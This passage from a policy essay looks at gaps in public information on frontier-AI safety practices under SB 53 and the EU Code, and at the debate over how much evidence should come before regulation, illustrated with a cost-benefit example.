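| Safeguards at release | The developer, and the AI Office through the full model report | A summary in large developers' model reports in California |
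| Time from discovering an incident to reporting it | The developer and the agency that receives the report | Anonymised summaries of incidents in California, from January 2027, which need not include the time |
| Security of model weights | The developer and, from 2028, its Illinois auditor | A general description in the framework, with redactions |
| Staff and computing devoted to safety | The developer | No figure |

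The Commission can demand more from developers, but it must protect their confidential information, so outside researchers depend mostly on what companies volunteer. In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. It also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Both figures are useful, but the alert time is only a target, and the 20% applies only to monitored activity. If that activity used a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add 2% to the total.

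Public documents are much easier to collect. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, along with a million discussions and 73 million recorded edits, for explicit references to the EU's AI Act. That solves the problem of small numbers, but an author can mention the Act without having changed a model or a test, and few of the pages concern frontier models.

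Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Developers could provide most of this information with almost no effort by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text. The AI Office already receives each update from companies that signed the Code, so it could measure how complete their accounts of the changes are without a new law.

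Some of this measurement is urgent because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards. To find out whether its audits make developers test for longer, Illinois will need a record of how long they tested in 2027. The state could ask for the same five measures every year and let researchers use them under a duty of confidentiality, as governments often do with tax and medical records.

### How much evidence to require before regulating

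These gaps matter to an older argument about whether governments should regulate frontier AI before they have good evidence of harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, took a similar position on policies that are costly or hard to reverse. This caution is reasonable, since a strict rule would waste money if the danger turned out not to exist.

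Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because developers hold most of the information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. The paper therefore separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do (for example, by banning a type of model), from process rules, which govern how they work (for example, by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents). A lack of evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, which would produce the missing evidence. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of 15 goals for such rules and the United States met one.

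Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and oil companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research, and that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

Bommasani was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, which came close to Casper's position. Bommasani and colleagues accept simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They still want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, but they recommend disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting partly because these would show how large that risk is. The two sides now disagree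 mainly about substantive rules such as licensing.

A simple calculation shows when it pays to gather evidence first. Suppose licensing would cost $10 billion a year. If the danger is real, it would prevent $20 billion of expected harm a year, and if not, it would prevent nothing. A government that thinks the two equally likely and starts at once can expect to gain nothing over ten years, because the average benefit equals the cost. If it first spends $100 million on a year of compulsory reporting that settles the question, and then introduces licensing only if the danger is real, its expected gain is

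9 × ½ × ($20 billion − $10 billion) − $0.1 billion = $44.9 billion

If the government is already 95% sure that the danger is real, it should act at once, because it can expect to gain $90 billion by acting now and about $85 billion by waiting.

The case for waiting depends on the reports settling the question within a year. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible next to the risks, which is probably right for companies of this size. But paperwork doesn't always produce evidence. Under SB 53, developers have produced frameworks with thresholds they chose themselves and summaries of internal risk that researchers can't read. If a year of reporting produced only more of these, the government in the example would have spent $100 million and its estimate would still be 50%.
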